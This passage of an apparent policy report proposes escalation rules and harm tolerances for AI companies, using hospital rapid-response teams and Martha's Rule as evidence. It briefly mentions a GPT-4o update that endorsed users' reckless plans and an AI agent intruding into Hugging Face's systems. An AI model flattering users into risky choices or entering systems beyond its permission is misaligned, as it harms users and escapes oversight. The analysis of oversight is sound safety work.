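- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

By October it was also adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

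A preset limit on sycophancy could have settled the argument before the launch. Suppose the old model endorsed a reckless plan in 2% of conversations where a user proposed one, and the new model did so in 3%. Testing each model on 10,000 such conversations would be enough to detect the difference, and a limit of 2.5% would have stopped the release without anyone having to weigh testers' impressions against metrics. But OpenAI would have had to think of measuring sycophancy first, so testers are still needed to notice problems that nobody has thought to measure.

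### Who should set the tolerances?

Nobody can set a sensible tolerance without a baseline, and no AI company appears to publish a continuous one. OpenAI's figures describe a single period, and the company warns that later figures may not be comparable. Small companies may never see enough cases to establish their own baseline, and Gomez and colleagues think developers will probably have to pool their data.

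Companies would first have to count the same thing. OpenAI reports the share of users who show certain signs in a week, while Sharma and colleagues report the share of conversations with a certain risk. If every user had 20 conversations a week and affected users showed signs in only one, 0.07% of users would correspond to 0.0035% of conversations. We could learn almost nothing about which chatbot is safer by comparing the two companies' published figures.

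The choice of baseline can also hide a slow increase. If a company compares each year with the one before and allows a rise of 20%, the harm can double in four years without breaching the limit. The company should also compare each year with a fixed starting point, and publicly explain any change to that point.

There is a good case for letting companies set their own tolerances, since they have the data and know their products. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to decide how much disruption to their important services would be intolerable. But an AI company may profit from the behaviour it is supposed to limit, as X's record engagement and GPT-4o's popularity with its first users suggest. Gomez and colleagues also warn that without common definitions, each company will choose its own baseline and nobody will examine the differences.

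Companies could reasonably set the limits on their internal charts, where they can adjust for false alarms, while regulators define the categories, require companies to report figures regularly and set ceilings for the most serious harms. For some harms, such as a sexualised image of a real child, a single confirmed case should always trigger escalation, and a chart is useful mainly for checking whether the fix has worked.

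## Who should be able to escalate, and who may overrule them?

Expert testers told OpenAI that its GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Many hospitals give that kind of unease more weight. In a rapid-response system, any nurse can summon a specialist team to a patient's bed without anyone else's agreement, either because a measurement such as heart rate has crossed a set limit or because of worry alone.

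### What happened when nurses could call for help

The MERIT trial tested medical emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomly chose which hospitals would introduce a team, and the others kept their usual cardiac arrest teams. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of baseline measurements, four months of training and six months with the teams operating. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

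The hospitals with teams did not do significantly better in MERIT, but the trial is only weak evidence against the teams. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* argues that MERIT's hospitals were too few and too varied for the trial to detect a benefit reliably. Staff in MERIT also made only 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. At the single hospital in the surgery study, staff had 12 months of preparation and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, and long-term mortality fell.

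MERIT may also have hidden a benefit by counting every unplanned admission to intensive care as a bad result, since a team that finds a patient getting worse will often send them there.

Later evidence is mixed. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a Cochrane review that found only two randomised trials worth including. One was MERIT, and in the other, a nurse-led service reduced hospital deaths. The reviewers judged the evidence inconclusive. In a French study of four hospitals, summarised in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016), unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions at the one hospital that introduced a team and did not change significantly at the other three. That comparison makes the study more convincing than a before-and-after count, although the hospital was not chosen at random. *Rapid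 response systems in acute hospital care* cites some studies with much larger improvements and others in which the teams made no difference or results got worse.

A right to escalate may achieve little if staff rarely use it. An AI company would need to train people to escalate, and then count how often they do.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13, after injuring her pancreas falling off her bike. Her family had told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

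Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can all ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha's Rule* (2026) notes that the standard NHS contract now requires all hospital trusts to adopt the rule's main parts.

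Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026. The latest outcome figures run only to May, by which time NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* reports 16,160 calls, 4,986 of them about acute deterioration. Doctors changed the treatment of 2,965 of these patients, and 664 of those changes were transfers, for example to intensive care.

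These counts can't show how many lives the rule has saved. A change in treatment can be as small as a blood test, and some patients would have got the same care a few hours later without a call. There is also no comparison group, and the team that answers the call decides both whether the patient is deteriorating and what to do about it. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* will study patient outcomes, workload and unintended effects across 221 hospital sites. It began in July 2026 and will take three years.

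### How often is a worried person right?

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls by who made them, which gives a rough positive predictive value for each group.

| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |

Calls from staff were right about twice as often as calls from families, but families made five times as many, so they found 65% of the deteriorating patients. A scheme open only to staff would have looked much more accurate but missed most of those patients.

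The staff figure is especially relevant to AI companies because these callers were usually disagreeing with colleagues. They used the rule when they thought the patient's own team wasn't responding, and the reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating in six cases out of ten. We can't assume that AI staff who disagree with their managers are right as often, because a violent conversation is harder to judge than a sick patient. Still, the result is a good reason not to dismiss persistent objectors.

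Worried people also notice cases that measurements miss. Hospitals use early warning scores, which combine readings such as heart rate and temperature, to decide which patients need urgent attention. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of these, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of the low-scoring patients were later transferred or had their treatment changed.

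That doesn't mean the scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because a high score usually brings a team without anyone using Martha's Rule, so the calls come disproportionately from patients with low scores. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the two methods. But NIHR's *Critical care outreach services in the NHS* (2009) found that scoring systems were poor at detecting critical illness and advised hospitals to use them only alongside clinical judgement. An automated monitor at an AI company probably needs human judgement alongside it too.

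### The disputes at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, but the company did not do so. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for overruling them. OpenAI denies the claims.

If the lawsuits' claims are true, people responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments made the final decision on a question of public safety. They may have judged the case honestly, but they also had reason to think about how a referral would look. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company has still faced an accusation for months that a short signed note from June 2025 might have settled.

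The New York Times has also reported that OpenAI set aside two employees' warnings about monitoring, months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff can raise such warnings about gaps in a company's defences before any agent has done anything wrong. An escalation rule that covers only incidents would exclude these warnings, so staff should also be able to escalate missing safeguards.

### Who should hold which power?

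One person should be enough to trigger a review. This proposal has the most evidence, because rapid-response systems and Martha's Rule both work this way and find patients whom the usual process missed. The evidence that they reduce deaths is much weaker. At an AI company, this right could also cover reversible steps such as pausing an internal test.

The right to escalate alone should not extend to calling the police. If any employee could do so, the most anxious one would in effect set the threshold for everyone. Suppose 12 employees read a harmless conversation and each has a 2% chance of wrongly thinking it needs a police referral. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful referral is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

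Giving several managers a veto can block justified referrals. If three managers must all agree, and each independently approves 80% of justified referrals, only about 51% would go ahead. This is a reason to have one named person decide, after hearing from lawyers and specialists who can advise but not block.

The person who decides whether to escalate should have no responsibility for launching products or protecting the company's image. This recommendation is based on reasoning about incentives. Martha's Rule sends a different team to review a hospital patient, but the published figures don't compare that team's decisions with those the patient's own team would have made. An independent decision-maker might also escalate too readily, because other people face the consequences of a delayed launch. The hospital figures are mildly reassuring about that risk, since reviewers recommended no intervention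 in 42% of the calls about acute deterioration.

The decision-maker also has to be available at night and at weekends. For an internal test, the safest default is to pause if nobody answers in time. A police referral shouldn't happen by default, so the company would need a deputy on call.

Each refusal should come with a written reason and a review date. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the note might have read, "No sign of a plan or a target. Check for new accounts and review in 30 days." Nobody appears to have tested whether such notes prevent harm, but they would let a company audit refusals later. Company lawyers may dislike them because a candid note can become evidence in a lawsuit, and reviewers who fear that may write bland ones. Writing a reason for every closed signal would take too long, so a company could require one only when a colleague had asked for escalation, since a mistake seems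 most likely and a record is most useful in those cases.

Finally, staff need someone to appeal to. Martha's Rule is a kind of appeal, so the 60% figure for staff calls is some evidence that appeals are worth hearing. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI employees can appeal to senior leadership if a request to disclose an incident is refused, but this covers only publication, not containment or calls to the police. It also wouldn't help if senior leaders had made the original decision, as The Next Web reported they did in the Tumbler Ridge case. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the refusal and doesn't report to the person who made it. One appeal with a deadline is probably enough, because the intervention window may be closing while people argue.

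Escalation rules don't work if employees are afraid to speak. More than 800 staff gave evidence to a review of maternity care in Nottingham, and many described senior clinicians and managers silencing them when they raised safety concerns. If a company creates a right to escalate and no junior employee ever uses it, the company should suspect that they are afraid to.

### Would open escalation flood reviewers?

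Letting anyone demand a review may overload reviewers with trivial complaints, as a low threshold can. An anonymous nurse who answers Martha's Rule calls describes something like this in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). The nurse's hospital had run a similar local scheme for years and received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient's condition. Wider publicity has since brought more calls about waiting times and other complaints.

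The national figures support the nurse's account. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) records 5,583 calls in the first 11 months, of which 41% concerned acute deterioration. Subtracting these from the totals to May 2026 gives the figures for the next ten months:

| | September 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls per month | 508 | 1,058 |
| Deterioration calls per month | 207 | 271 |
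| Share about deterioration | 41% | 26% |

Monthly calls rose by about 550, but deterioration calls rose by only 64, or roughly one for every nine extra calls. During this time, the scheme also expanded to more hospitals and changed how it recorded outcomes, so growing awareness may not explain the whole decline.

Although the share has fallen, hospitals still receive few calls. The record total of 1,678 calls in July 2026 averaged fewer than eight for each of the 221 hospital sites. A trial in the emergency departments of seven trusts produced 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff. Some of the calls that weren't about deterioration were still useful. By March 2026, 37% of them had raised another clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a medication error.

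Even a service that gets few calls needs staff to answer them. The Intensive Care Society and two other critical care groups warned that Martha's Rule depends on properly resourced outreach teams, which many hospitals lacked. If a company opens an escalation line without giving anyone time to answer it, calls will queue and staff will soon learn that calling is pointless.

The hospital figures are a better guide to calls from employees than to reports from the public. In July 2026, hospitals received about one Martha's Rule call for every 900 admissions. At that rate, a service with a million accounts would get about 1,100 reports a month, which is manageable, but one with 800 million users would get nearly 900,000. Some would be malicious, because it is much easier to make a false report about an ex-partner's chatbot account than about a patient whom a doctor can examine.

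An AI company should therefore run separate reporting lines. Employees could reach a human reviewer directly, as could organisations such as Hugging Face that find an AI agent in their systems. Reports from the public would need sorting first, with complaints about billing or bad answers sent elsewhere, as the nurse recommends for complaints about waiting times. The company should still keep a public line, because it may depend on relatives for news of a banned user.
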